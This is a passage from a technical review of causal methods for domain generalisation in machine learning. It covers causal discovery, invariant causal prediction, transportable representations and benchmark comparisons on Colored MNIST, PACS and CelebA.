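In the coin example, the raw difference in Y between X = 1 and X = 0 is 0.5. Suppose a hidden U raises the probability that Y = 1 by s, whatever the value of X, and the share of cases with U is higher by d when X = 1 than when X = 0. The raw difference is then the true effect plus s × d, so the true effect is zero only if s × d = 0.5. A confounder with s = 0.5 could explain the whole difference only if it were present in every case with X = 1 and absent from every case with X = 0. A researcher who finds confounding this strong implausible can conclude that X has some effect without knowing what U is. For indirect effects,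 Imai and colleagues similarly calculate how strongly the hidden influences on the mediator and outcome would have to be correlated to change the conclusion.

For domain generalisation, the natural version is to calculate how far a new domain would have to differ from training before another predictor became better. In the coin example, X agrees with U in 80% of training cases. If only this agreement changes, the ordinary training probabilities remain better than the adjusted ones until the agreement falls below 65%. A researcher can then consider whether such a drop is likely in the domains where the model will be used.

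The main experiments of Bellot and van der Schaar and of Prashant and colleagues report accuracy under chosen shifts but no threshold of this kind. Bellot and van der Schaar come closest by plotting the error of several predictors against the size of a shift, since the point where two curves cross is such a threshold. In Colored MNIST, the threshold is close to the training data. The colour rule does worse than the shape rule when colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time, and in one training domain the agreement is only 80%.

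## What data can reveal about the graph

All the methods so far assume a graph. Causal discovery is the attempt to infer the graph from data instead. It usually narrows the possibilities to a set of graphs, and data from several domains can narrow them further. Even then, it is often unclear whether an attribute is an effect of the label or only shares a cause with it.

### Graphs that fit the same data

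With only a label Y and an attribute Z from one domain, nobody can learn the direction of influence, however large the sample. Any joint distribution factorises in two ways:

$$P(y, z) = P(y)\,P(z \mid y) = P(z)\,P(y \mid z)$$

The graph Y → Z can produce any joint distribution of Y and Z by drawing Y from P(Y) and then Z from P(Z | Y). The graph Z → Y can produce the same distribution by drawing Z from P(Z) and then Y from P(Y | Z). A hidden common cause, Y ← U → Z, can also produce it, for example if U is a pair of values drawn from the joint distribution and Y and Z each copy their own value from the pair.

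With three or more variables, graphs can differ in the independences they imply. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences, which happens exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders. An unshielded collider is a collider A → C ← B where no arrow joins A and B. The chain A → M → B, the reversed chain A ← M ← B and the fork A ← M → B are therefore equivalent, while the collider A → M ← B is not equivalent to any other graph.

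Researchers draw a whole class as a single graph with two kinds of edge. An arrow means that every graph in the class has that arrow, and an undirected edge means that its direction differs between graphs in the class. The undirected edge has a definite direction in the true graph, but the independences do not determine it, so the lack of an arrowhead does not mean that the influence is weak or mutual.

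### Faithfulness and hidden causes

A typical algorithm tests which variables are independent given which others, then looks for the class of graphs that implies the same independences. This works only if every independence in the data comes from blocked paths and not from a numerical coincidence, an assumption called faithfulness.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, give a model that violates it:

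- X₂ ← noise
- X₃ ← −X₂ + noise
- Y ← X₂ + X₃ + noise

X₂ raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through X₃, so X₂ and Y are independent even though X₂ causes Y. They are dependent given X₃. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would therefore infer the collider X₂ → X₃ ← Y, which omits the arrow from X₂ to Y and reverses the one from X₃ to Y.

Exact cancellation is improbable if the coefficients are arbitrary numbers, but near-cancellation can look the same in a limited sample. If the coefficient of X₂ in the second line were −0.95 and all noise had variance 1, the correlation between X₂ and Y would be about 0.035. A standard test would need about 6,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

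Many algorithms also assume that there are no hidden common causes and no selection bias. Others allow for hidden causes, but their output is less informative. An arrowhead at Z on the edge between Y and Z then means only that Z does not cause Y. Either Y causes Z or a hidden variable influences both.

### Adjustment when some edges are undirected

A researcher who knows only the class can still look for an adjustment set that is valid in every graph in it. In *A generalized back-door criterion*, Maathuis and Colombo adapt Pearl's two conditions for this purpose:

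- W contains no possible descendant of A, meaning no variable that one can reach from A without going against an arrow.
- W blocks every path that might be a backdoor path, including those that begin with an undirected edge at A.

Maathuis and Colombo prove that the second condition has to hold only for paths where each variable between the ends is clearly either a collider or a non-collider.

If there are no hidden variables, you can check whether such a set exists by removing all the arrows out of A and keeping the undirected edges. If B has no arrow into A and is not a possible descendant of A in the remaining graph, the variables with a definite arrow into A form a valid set. Otherwise, no set meets the criterion.

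The check fails for A – M – B with both edges undirected, which also occurs in one of their examples. The class contains the chains A → M → B and A ← M ← B and the fork A ← M → B. Adjusting for M is necessary in the fork but wrong in the chain A → M → B. No other formula works for all three graphs either, because A affects B in only one of them.

The same conflict arises in the earlier example with F = 0.5Y + 0.5Z, where the total effect of the label is 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the direction of the arrow between Y and Z. A researcher who cannot determine the direction can only report both numbers.

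When no set of variables meets the criterion, the effect may still be known. For example, if B is known to cause A, no set does, but the effect of A on B is zero.

Hidden variables make the criterion stricter, because an arrow A → B in the estimated graph no longer rules out a hidden U that influences both. A third variable C can rule out U if C has an arrow into A and is independent of B given A. If U existed, A would be a collider on the path C → A ← U → B, so conditioning on A would make C and B dependent. Maathuis and Colombo call A → B a visible edge in this case and treat an invisible edge as a possible backdoor path. If only A and B are recorded, the edge is always invisible and the criterion cannot supply an adjustment set. In domain generalisation, the domain might serve as C.

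Their criterion does not allow for unrecorded selection, so it does not cover a collection of photographs filtered by content unless the filter is recorded in the data.

### What a change of domain can orient

The domain E helps to orient arrows because nothing in a picture influences which domain it comes from. Suppose the attribute becomes more or less common between domains while the label frequencies stay the same:

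| | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that show a cow | 50% | 50% |
| Cows on grass | 90% | 60% |
| Camels on grass | 50% | 20% |
| All pictures with grass | 70% | 40% |

Animal and domain are independent overall, but not among pictures with the same landscape. Cows appear in 64% of the first domain's grass pictures and 75% of the second's. Under faithfulness, this pattern implies that the landscape is a collider, E → Z ← Y.

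The landscape therefore does not cause the animal. If it did, and the rule linking them stayed the same, 64% of the pictures with grass and 17% of those without would show a cow in both domains. Only 36% of the pictures in the second domain, which has less grass, would then show a cow. The rule could have changed by exactly the amount needed to keep the share of cows at 50%, but the faithfulness assumption excludes such coincidences.

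A hidden common cause is still possible, because E → Z ← U → Y implies the same independences among the recorded variables. It can also reproduce every figure in the table. For example, U could be a hidden fair coin, with the picture showing a cow in 90% of cases when U = 1 and 10% when U = 0. Within each domain, the landscape would depend on U and not on the animal, with grass in 95% of cases when U = 1 and 45% when U = 0 in the first domain, and in 65% and 15% in the second. The two domains therefore do not show whether the 40-point difference in grass between cows and camels comes from an indirect effect of the label or from a common cause. More domains of this kind would not help, since a hidden variable that fully determined the animal could produce the same data in any of them.

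A domain that changes the label directly would show whether the animal influences the landscape or a hidden common cause, U, influences both. Suppose somebody replaced animals so that 80% were cows, and the landscape otherwise arose as in the first domain. The share of pictures with grass would rise from 70% to 82% if the animal influences the landscape, but stay at 70% if there is a hidden common cause instead. The researcher has to know that the domain acted on the animals and not on U. A different country could change both.

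The argument also assumes that nobody has adjusted the label frequencies. Suppose the landscape does cause the animal, and 36% of the pictures in the second domain show cows. A curator who wants balanced classes discards camel pictures until half of those remaining show cows. In the remaining pictures, 72% of cows and 22% of camels stand on grass. Animal and domain are now independent, so the landscape looks like a collider, and the analyst wrongly excludes the arrow from landscape to animal. Many benchmarks have balanced classes, so constant label frequencies in a benchmark are weak evidence about the direction of an arrow.

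### Why Colored MNIST orients nothing

In Colored MNIST, the colours as well as the labels are equally common in every domain. The shares of each combination in the two training domains are:

| | First domain, red | First domain, green | Second domain, red | Second domain, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 45% | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Label 0 | 5% | 45% | 10% | 40% |

The actual program computes the colour from the label, with an error rate that depends on the domain. The data would have the same distribution if the program instead chose the colour by coin toss and computed the label from it with the same error rates. The domain would then affect the label instead of the colour.

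The dataset also violates faithfulness. The domain influences colour, yet colour and label are each independent of the domain. If faithfulness held, no arrow would join the domain to either of them, and the table would have to be the same in both domains. The table differs between domains, so no graph of the three variables is faithful to these data.

Adding shape to the data, as a single bit, does not reveal the direction of the arrow between label and colour. The original order is shape → label → colour, with the domain acting on colour. The reverse order, colour → label → shape with the domain acting on the label, gives the same probability for every combination of shape, label and colour in each domain. We know the direction in Colored MNIST only because Arjovsky and colleagues published the program that generates the data.

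### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues set themselves a narrower task than finding the whole graph. Their method, invariant causal prediction, looks only for the direct causes of Y among the recorded variables. They assume that Y depends on its direct causes in the same way in every domain, with noise of the same distribution. Domains may change anything else, and nobody needs to know what they change. The method has three steps:

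1. For every set S of recorded variables, test whether the distribution of Y given S is the same in all domains.
2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Return the variables that belong to every set that passed.

The proof of the guarantee is short and does not use faithfulness. The set of true direct causes passes unless the test makes an error, which happens with probability at most α, say 5%. If it passes, every variable common to all passing sets must belong to it. So with probability at least 95%, every variable in the answer is a direct cause. However, the answer may leave out some causes and may be empty.

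One example is the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, where Y is X₁ plus noise and X₂ is Y plus noise. The domains may differ only in the variance of X₁, or also in the noise of X₂.

| Set | Only X₁ changes | The noise of X₂ changes too |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | fails | fails |
| X₁ | passes | passes |
| X₂ | fails | fails |
| X₁ and X₂ | passes | fails |
| Answer | X₁ | X₁ |

The left-hand column shows why step 3 is necessary. The set with both variables passes although X₂ is an effect of Y.

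If the label frequencies are the same in every domain, the empty set passes, so the answer is always empty. This happens in Colored MNIST. Shape also passes there, because it agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training domains, while colour fails, alone or together with shape. Someone who only wants to predict the label can use shape, the most accurate set that passes. This does not show that shape causes the label, because shape would also pass in the two-bit version, where the label causes the shape.

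The answer is also empty if every set fails. This would happen in the first example from Arjovsky and colleagues, where the noise in Y has a different variance in each domain. Their method can still use X₁ there, because the average of Y given X₁ does not change. If the answer is empty because no set passes, the data contradict the assumption about Y, at least for the recorded variables. If it is empty even though some sets pass, the assumption may hold, but the tests have not confirmed it.

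The number of direct causes the method finds depends on what the domains change. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, it finds all of them if, for every variable other than Y, some domain changes only that variable and moves it away from its usual mean. Fewer changes are often enough, but changing an effect of Y only rules out that effect as a candidate cause.

The basic version assumes that no hidden variable influences both Y and its recorded causes. Peters and colleagues also describe a version that allows such a variable, provided the domain does not affect it. The domain then works much like an instrumental variable. The remaining error in Y must have the same distribution in every domain, but it no longer has to be independent of the causes. Testing this takes a lot of computation, because ordinary regression cannot find the coefficients and the work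 needed for a direct search grows exponentially with the number of variables.

In 100 simulated settings with 1,000 datasets each, the method included a false cause in at most about 5% of datasets, as guaranteed. Every other method had an error rate of 40% or more in some settings. However, the method's caution meant that it was the best at recovering exactly the right set in only 23 settings, whereas LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was the best in 54.

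### Invariance in place of a graph

A predictor can work in a new domain without using the causes of the label. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, study when this is justified for a representation φ(X), which can be any function of the input. They call φ transportable if the training data and the assumptions together determine P(Y | φ(X)) in the new domain. With a graph that marks which mechanisms differ between domains, one can derive this from the graph. Without one, they rely on two assumptions:

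- **Causal mechanistic stability.** All domains have the same graph, and every mechanism that is the same in all training domains is also the same in the new one.
- **r-faithfulness.** If P(Y | φ(X)) is the same in two training domains, the reason is a blocked path between domain and label and not a coincidence.

Under these assumptions, φ is transportable if and only if P(Y | φ(X)) is the same in all training domains. Transportability requires this invariance because the first assumption allows the new domain to be identical to any training domain. If P(Y | φ(X)) differs between two training domains, it therefore has at least two possible values in the new domain. Invariance is also sufficient, because it is explained by blocked paths and the new domain brings no new influences that could open them.

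With enough data from every training domain, researchers can test the invariance itself, but not mechanistic stability, which concerns a domain without data. This assumption rules out cases like the earlier background texture, whose relation to the label was stable in training and then reversed. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also point out that the assumption cannot express everything an expert may know. If the training data came from the United States and China and the new domain were India, the assumption would still allow India's economy to be identical to one of the other two. A researcher with a graph could exclude this, and could sometimes justify predictors that fail the invariance test.

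The second assumption fails in Colored MNIST. Suppose φ records only whether shape and colour indicate the same label. In every domain, half of the images where they agree have label 1, and so do half of the images where they disagree, so the label's distribution given φ is invariant. But φ is an effect of colour, which is a collider between domain and label, so holding φ fixed opens the path between them. The invariance holds anyway because the dataset is symmetric. The failure is harmless because φ carries no information about the label in any domain, including the test domain.

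Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also identify a weakness in one form of IRM. If the loss counts only right and wrong answers, colour satisfies IRM's condition in Colored MNIST. The best rule based on colour is to answer 1 for red and 0 for green in both training domains, although the probability of label 1 given red is 90% in one and 80% in the other. A loss that depends on the predicted probabilities would reflect the difference. They propose instead that one classifier should be best in all domains for every relative weighting of the two kinds of error. Colour would not meet this condition. If wrongly answering 1 were penalised so heavily that 1 was the best answer only when its probability exceeded 85%, the best answer for red images would differ between the domains. They leave open whether anyone can train a network this way with limited data.

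### A graph over learned features

All these results take the variables as given, but an image consists of pixels. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *iDAG*, train a network to extract d features and at the same time fit one graph over those features and the label, shared by all domains. A matrix A holds the strength of each possible arrow. Training minimises the error in reconstructing every variable from its parents, plus a penalty that favours few arrows, subject to

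$$\mathrm{Tr}\left(e^{A \odot A}\right) - (d+1) = 0$$

where A ⊙ A is the matrix of squared strengths. Its powers add up the routes through the graph, and the trace collects those that return to their starting point. If there are none, the trace equals the number of variables, d + 1, so the constraint excludes cycles. The classifier then uses only features from which arrows lead to the label.

Huang and colleagues assume that the invariant features cause the label, that the label causes the spurious features, and that all noise terms are independent, which excludes hidden common causes. They acknowledge that several graphs can fit the same data, and they respond by fitting a single graph to all domains. But this can still leave the direction of an arrow undetermined. In Colored MNIST, an arrow from label to colour could be the same in every domain, and so could an arrow from colour to label.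 Excluding cycles rules out having both arrows, but it does not determine which, if either, is present.

The choice of graph therefore depends only on the reconstruction error, which changes with the variables' units. Suppose Y has variance 1 and Z equals Y plus independent noise of variance 1. With squared errors, the correct graph Y → Z has a total error of 1 + 1 = 2, while the reversed graph has a higher error of 2 for Z plus 0.5 for Y, or 2.5. If all values of Z are halved, the correct graph's error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and the reversed graph's is lower, at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. *iDAG* uses a different loss for the label and normalises the average features of each class, but the comparison can still be affected by the scale of an individual feature, which in a network is set by training.

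The method nevertheless predicts well. On Colored MNIST, it reached 71.8% accuracy in the reversed domain, compared with 67.5% for IRM and 10.8% for ERM. Without the constraint against cycles, accuracy fell to 11.2%. But it also fell to 23.5% or 30.1% when Huang and colleagues removed one or the other of two losses that pull features of the same class together, so the graph alone does not explain the result. They also chose among trained networks by accuracy in the test domain, and the matching experiments showed that the choice of network can by itself change accuracy on this dataset by tens of percentage points. On PACS, the method beat the best competing method by 0.4 points.

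These experiments measure accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about the graph's arrows. In a synthetic test with ready-made features and known true relations, the method recovered those relations, and its error was close to the lowest possible.

### Two auxiliary environments

A recent theorem appears much stronger. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that one base domain and two auxiliary domains are enough to identify the whole graph, regardless of the number of variables or the form of the relations between them. Earlier results needed more domains for larger graphs or strong assumptions about the noise.

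In the two-variable case X₁ → X₂, X₂ depends on X₁ and its own noise S₂. Subtracting the log density in an auxiliary domain from the log density in the base domain, then differentiating with respect to X₂, gives a product of two factors. One describes how S₂ changes with X₂ and is the same in all domains, because the domains share the mechanism that produces X₂. The other depends only on S₂. Dividing the result for the first auxiliary domain by the result for the second cancels the shared factor, leaving a ratio that depends only on S₂ and is therefore independent of X₁. The corresponding ratio for X₁ depends on both noise terms, so it is not independent of X₂. The variable whose ratio is independent of the other variables comes last in the causal order. In a larger graph, one removes that variable and repeats the procedure.

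The proof needs all of the following:

- The graph has no cycles, there are no hidden common causes, and nobody selected the sample.
- The noise terms determine the variables through a smooth function that one can invert.
- The distributions are faithful to the graph, in a version extended to the ratios.
- The distribution of every noise term changes between domains, and the changes are not aligned in a particular way.

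The first assumption excludes the ambiguity that matters most for domain generalisation. The theorem can orient an arrow between label and attribute only after somebody has ruled out that a hidden variable or selection produced their correlation. The second excludes ordinary class labels, because many different noise values give the same label, such as "cow" or "camel". The fourth conflicts with invariant causal prediction, which requires the noise in the label to stay the same across domains. Two domains with almost equal noise would satisfy the fourth assumption in theory but provide little information in a limited sample.

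Montagna and Locatello report that data can reveal when some noise terms have not changed. They consider faithfulness a mild assumption because violations are exceptional, but they warn that their conclusions depend heavily on there being no cycles or hidden causes.

Montagna and Locatello test their algorithm on synthetic data with 3,000 cases per domain. They measure error as the share of true arrows that contradict the estimated causal order. The error was about 0.1 with three variables and 0.3 with twenty, while the competing methods did no better than a random order. Those methods came from work on single datasets and cannot, even in principle, determine the direction of the arrows from this kind of data. Montagna and Locatello present their algorithm mainly as a check on the theory and leave practical methods to later work.

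### Testing a discovered graph

Each method relies on at least one assumption that its own data cannot confirm, so the result has to be tested against other evidence. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) notes that the output of causal discovery in general is hard to validate with the data at hand, so the analyst does not know whether to trust it.

Peters and colleagues could test some of their claims against interventions they had held back. Their yeast data covered the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They predicted the effect of deleting a gene using only other deletions, then checked the prediction against the strain without that gene. They counted a predicted effect as real if the target gene's activity was in the highest or lowest 1% of its normal range. Random guesses would have been right about 9% of the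 time. A comparable test for cows and grass would need photographs showing whether the landscape changed after somebody exchanged the animals.

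## Whether causal assumptions improve prediction in new domains

A correct causal graph may not help prediction, and a method can improve predictions even when its causal assumptions are false. For example, the matching method of Li and colleagues improved predictions on face photographs, where the correlation came from selection and not from the indirect effect that the method assumes. Judging a causal method therefore takes separate evidence on whether its assumptions are true and whether using them lowers the error in a new domain.

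### A correct graph and a larger error

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example where the two come apart. The task is to predict skin cancer (Y) from two causes of the disease, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄. Patients in the new domain have a different skin tone, which affects the symptom X₃. In the linear version of the example, Y is a number and every noise term has variance 1:

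- X₁ ← noise, X₂ ← noise
- Y ← X₁ + X₂ + noise
- X₃ ← Y + noise
- X₄ ← Y + noise

In the new domain, the assignments for X₁, X₂ and X₃ each add a constant t, while those for Y and X₄ stay the same. With plenty of training data, linear regression on different sets of features has these average squared errors:

| Features used | Training domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 | 2 + t² |
| X₁, X₂ | 1 | 1 |
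| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.33 + t²/9 |

ERM would find the predictor that uses all four features, which is one third of their sum. The extra t in X₃ therefore moves its prediction by t/3 without changing Y. Its error is still lower than that of the predictor based on the two causes until t reaches about 2.45. Someone who had the right graph and used only the causes of Y would therefore predict worse than ERM under any smaller shift. Adding the stable symptom X₄ to the two causes lowers this threshold to 1.22.

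Partial knowledge can do more harm. When two training domains differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, returns X₁ alone. This is correct because X₁ is a cause of Y, but the predictor that uses only X₁ has the largest error in the table for every value of t.

### Comparisons with ERM

The best-known evidence against causal methods comes from DomainBed, the benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). When every method got the same random search over settings and no access to the test domain, the existing methods did not consistently beat ERM. Kostin and colleagues cite that paper and Nastl and Hardt's *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024) for the observation that ERM often outperforms invariance-based methods on realistic benchmarks. They give two reasons, both of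 which the skin-cancer example illustrates. The training domains often do not determine which features are invariant, and even when they do, a predictor restricted to those features may be weak in the target domain.

Defenders of causal methods can fairly object that benchmarks such as PACS, where the domains differ mainly in visual style, contain little correlation shift. If no correlation between label and attribute changes, a method that removes unstable correlations cannot show a benefit. This does not explain the results on Colored MNIST, where the correlation shift is extreme. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, ERM averaged 51.5% accuracy over the three domains, and 12 of the 13 other existing methods averaged between 51.4% and 52.1%. The exception, ARM, averaged 56.2% but scored only 10.2% in its worst domain. Its average in the other two must have been about 79%, more than shape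 alone can give, so it was evidently using colour.

The alternatives compare slightly better with ERM on photographs. In the CelebA task of recognising a smile when neckties are correlated with the label, all 13 averaged between 0.3 and 2.2 points above ERM's 52.7%. In the task with beards and hats, three of them did worse than ERM. None came close to solving either task. The usual validation images were partly responsible, as the matching experiments showed.

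The objection also creates a problem for those who make it if the domains where people use these models resemble PACS more than Colored MNIST, because methods that target correlation shift would then have little to offer there, even if their theory is sound.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, offer a different explanation. They look for a predictor that is the best possible one in every domain at once, which requires that

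- it is the best possible predictor in every training domain, and
- the features it computes keep all the information about the causal part of the input.

Neither condition guarantees success. Success is guaranteed only if the predictor is best in every training domain and one of three further conditions holds: the features depend only on the causal part, the training domains cover every combination of causal and other factors, or the predictor remains optimal on images altered in every way that leaves the causal part intact. Nobody can verify these further conditions with only a few training domains. According to Vuong and colleagues, the usual penalties are designed to enforce them anyway and may destroy causal information in the process. For example, a penalty that makes the features look alike in all domains can erase a useful feature that happens to be more common in one of them. They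 argue that ensembles, which combine several networks or several stages of one network's training, preserve more information, and they note that ensemble methods such as SWAD beat ERM by a large margin.

This account fits diversity shift better than correlation shift. It assumes that an attribute carries no further information about the label once the causal part of the input is known. In Colored MNIST, colour does add information, and it predicts the label more accurately than digit shape in both training domains. The first of the supposedly necessary conditions would therefore select the colour-based predictor, which fails in the test domain.

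### Choosing with a few labelled examples

Labelled examples from the new domain can help a researcher choose between a safe predictor and an accurate one. Using them makes the problem supervised domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation. Kostin and colleagues ask how many such examples a researcher needs when they know only part of the causal graph.

They represent partial knowledge as a list of candidate feature sets. Each candidate is a set that could be invariant, meaning that the distribution of Y given those features could be the same in the training data and the new domain. In the skin-cancer graph, the list depends on what the researcher knows:

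| Knowledge | Candidate sets |
|---|---|
| The graph, and which mechanisms have changed | {X₁, X₂, X₄} |
| The graph, but not whether X₄ has changed | {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₂, X₄} |
| Only that Y given the features was stable across two training domains that differ in X₁ | the eight sets that contain X₁ |
| Nothing | all 16 sets |

The list of candidates always includes the set of all features, in case the shift is small. If there are no hidden common causes, a researcher who knows the whole graph is left with one best invariant set, which contains every feature except the effects of Y whose mechanisms have changed and the descendants of those effects. With hidden common causes, the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of features, even if the whole graph is known.

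The procedure for choosing among the candidates is as follows:

1. Fit one linear predictor for each candidate set on the training data, and divide the labelled examples from the new domain into two halves.
2. Fit a further predictor on the first half alone. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from it by more than sampling error would explain. If none is left, use this predictor.
3. On the second half, find a good weighted average of the remaining candidates. Discard the candidates that are too far from the average, and repeat with the rest until the list stops changing.

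Step 2 protects against negative transfer, which means ending up with a worse predictor than one would get by ignoring the training domains.

Let n be the number of labelled examples from the new domain, d the number of features and k the number of candidates left after step 2. The excess error of a predictor is the difference between its error in the new domain and that of the best linear predictor there. Let ε* be the excess error of the best candidate. With unlimited training data, the main theorem bounds the excess error of the result, up to constants and with high probability, by

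$$\min\left\{\frac{d}{n},\;\; \varepsilon^* + \Delta_{max}\right\}$$

The first term is what regression on the new examples alone would achieve. Δ_max is the largest margin that the procedure cannot detect, where a candidate's margin Δ is the difference between its error and that of the best candidate. If ε* is small, Δ_max is zero as soon as every other candidate has a margin of at least a constant times

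$$\frac{\log k}{n}$$

The procedure then does as well as the best candidate, although nobody told it which one that was.

This expression has n where the standard guarantee for simply picking the candidate with the lowest average error on the new examples has √n. For a margin of 0.1, the number of examples needed is therefore a constant times 10 rather than a constant times 100. The reason is easiest to see when the best candidate is almost the best linear predictor. The predictions of a rival with margin Δ then typically differ from the best candidate's by √Δ. On a single example, the gap between their squared errors fluctuates in proportion to √Δ, so the average gap over n examples fluctuates in proportion to √(Δ/n). This falls below Δ once n exceeds a constant times 1/Δ.

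If the best candidate is further from the best linear predictor, two candidates can make very different predictions with almost the same error. Choosing between them is then difficult, but their average has a lower error than either, so step 3 uses averages.

The number of candidates matters less, because the required number of examples grows only with its logarithm. Going from the eight sets that contain X₁ to all 16 raises log k from 2.1 to 2.8, so the required number of examples rises by a third. Whatever the target error, n must also be at least of the order of d log d, whereas regression on the new examples alone needs about d/ε of them for an excess error of ε. The theorem does not specify the constants, so none of these expressions gives an actual sample size.

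Kostin and colleagues also prove a converse for two candidates. If n is below a certain multiple of 1/Δ, then for every method there are domains in which its excess error is at least Δ/8 with a probability that does not shrink to zero. A method that has to pick one of the two will, in some domains, pick the worse one with such a probability. If the margin between the candidates is small, this mistake adds only that margin to the error. Whether a longer list requires the extra factor of log k remains open.

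In the skin-cancer example, the margin between {X₁, X₂, X₄} and all four features is |t²/9 − 1/6|. It is zero at t = 1.22 and 0.83 at t = 3, and it keeps growing with the square of the shift. Kostin and colleagues show that invariant sets keep their error while the error of every other set grows with t², for almost all linear models without hidden common causes in which the new domain adds something to some of the variables other than Y. Choosing between sets is therefore easier when the shift is large.

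Their simulation of the example used four or eight labelled examples and compared three lists of feature sets, containing two sets, the eight sets that include X₁, and all 16 possible sets. For small shifts, the three lists gave almost the same error because the procedure chose all four features each time. For large shifts, it chose X₁, X₂ and X₄ from all three lists, even the list of all 16, which uses no causal knowledge. The shorter lists did better only for medium shifts, which were too large to ignore but too small for a few examples to reveal, and much of that advantage disappeared with eight examples instead of four.

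One of two experiments with real measurements used a light tunnel, a laboratory apparatus with a lamp, polarisers and sensors, whose causal graph is known because people built it. The candidates were the sets of variables that passed a test of invariance in three training domains with 10,000 measurements each. The new domain came from a strong intervention on the apparatus. In that domain, the predictor fitted to all the training data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression, which protects against shifts of limited size, and then invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error with few labelled examples, and with more of them it also beat picking the candidate that looked best.

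The task in the other experiment was to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others. No feature set passed the test of invariance, so the list contained all 512 sets. The experiment therefore tested the procedure for choosing a feature set rather than the value of causal knowledge.

The candidate with the lowest error in the new domain need not be invariant, as the case of small t shows. In their appendix, Kostin and colleagues construct a model in which all features but one cause Y and only one mechanism changes. Even if the researcher knows the graph and which mechanism changes, any list certain to include the best feature set must contain more than half of all possible sets. With ten features, that is at least 513 out of 1,024.

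### Invariance with a hidden confounder

The failure to find an invariant set in the gene data is typical of systems with many hidden common causes. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, propose an invariance that can hold in such systems. In their example, a panel of people answer moral questions, such as whether a scientist should test an intelligence drug on a volunteer who risks permanent mental impairment. The input X is the question, the label Y is the answer, and the hidden U is the respondent's moral outlook. People choose which questions to answer, so U influences both X and Y. P(y | x) is therefore the average of P(y | x, u) weighted by P(u | x). Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call P(u | x) abduction, because it is an inference about who answered the question, and they let it change between panels. They call P(y | x, u), the distribution of answers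 to a question among people with a given outlook, deduction, and assume it is the same everywhere. IRM and invariant causal prediction in effect require both factors to be stable for the features they use, unless changes in the two happen to cancel.

With this weaker assumption by itself, the training data would put no limit on the probability that Y = 1 given X = 1 in a new domain. In the earlier coin example, this probability was 0.70 in training. The true decomposition, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3, would allow any value between 0.3 and 0.8 in a new domain. But 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 also gives 0.70, and it would allow any value between 0 and 1.

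Jalaldoust and Bareinboim get a limit by assuming that both factors depend in an essentially linear way on the features of a pre-trained network with fixed weights. A linear operation on those features can then simulate a new domain by replacing the abduction part and leaving the deduction part unchanged. Training becomes a game in which an adversary looks for the most harmful domain of this kind and the learner minimises its error there. They prove that the game yields the best worst-case predictor if the optimisation is perfect. The method thus assumes less about causal structure than IRM but more about the network. Many concepts seem to have linear representations in large networks, but they acknowledge that this motivates the assumption without implying it.

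On Colored MNIST with the correlation reversed, the method reached 76% accuracy, while ERM, IRM, VREx, CORAL and two other methods stayed around 10%. Shape alone gives 75%, so a score clearly above that would mean that the model used colour in reverse or that the label noise was different. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim describe the results as competitive on PACS and Office-Home, where the assumption holds only approximately.

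### Larger pre-trained models

Li and colleagues tested the common view that causal assumptions won't matter once models are large enough and trained on enough data. They used CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, and EVA, an image model with a billion parameters. They kept each network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features. For comparison, they used ResNet-50, a much smaller standard network.

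| Average accuracy | Colored MNIST | CelebA, beard and hat | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, familiar domains | 86.6% | 83.6% | 96.3% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50, new domain | 51.5% | 52.0% | 85.5% | 66.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B, new domain | 52.2% | 54.8% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L, new domain | 52.5% | 53.8% | 98.4% | 88.3% |
| EVA, new domain | 51.3% | 53.6% | 98.7% | 90.7% |
| ResNet-50 with matching, new domain | 71.2% | 66.1% | 84.8% | 65.7% |

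On PACS and Office-Home, the two largest models did better in a new domain than ResNet-50 did in familiar ones, presumably because their training data already included sketches and cartoons. Model size made almost no difference on Colored MNIST and CelebA, the two datasets with correlation shift. Going from the smaller to the larger CLIP model raised the score by 6.0 points on Office-Home and 0.3 on Colored MNIST, and lowered it by a point on CelebA.

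CLIP can recognise digits, but its average accuracy is low because the linear classifier learned from coloured digits, and in the hardest case colour predicted the label better than shape did in both training domains. A better network makes both shape and colour easier to read, but it does not change which of them predicts the label better in that data. An average of 52.5% would result from about 74% in the two easier domains and 10% in the hardest.

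These models date from 2022 or earlier, and a newer one could score differently. But the explanation does not depend on network size, so a larger network with a classifier trained in the same way should have the same problem. Consistent with this, ERM still scored about 10% on the reversed domain in Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's 2026 comparison.

Newer models that follow written instructions can avoid the problem. Such a model could be asked whether the digit is 5 or more. If it read every digit correctly, it would be right 75% of the time in all three domains, because it would never have learned from the coloured examples. The person who writes the instruction supplies the knowledge that shape matters and colour does not, so this approach is less help to a hospital that does not know which property of its X-rays is misleading.

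### What robust decisions require

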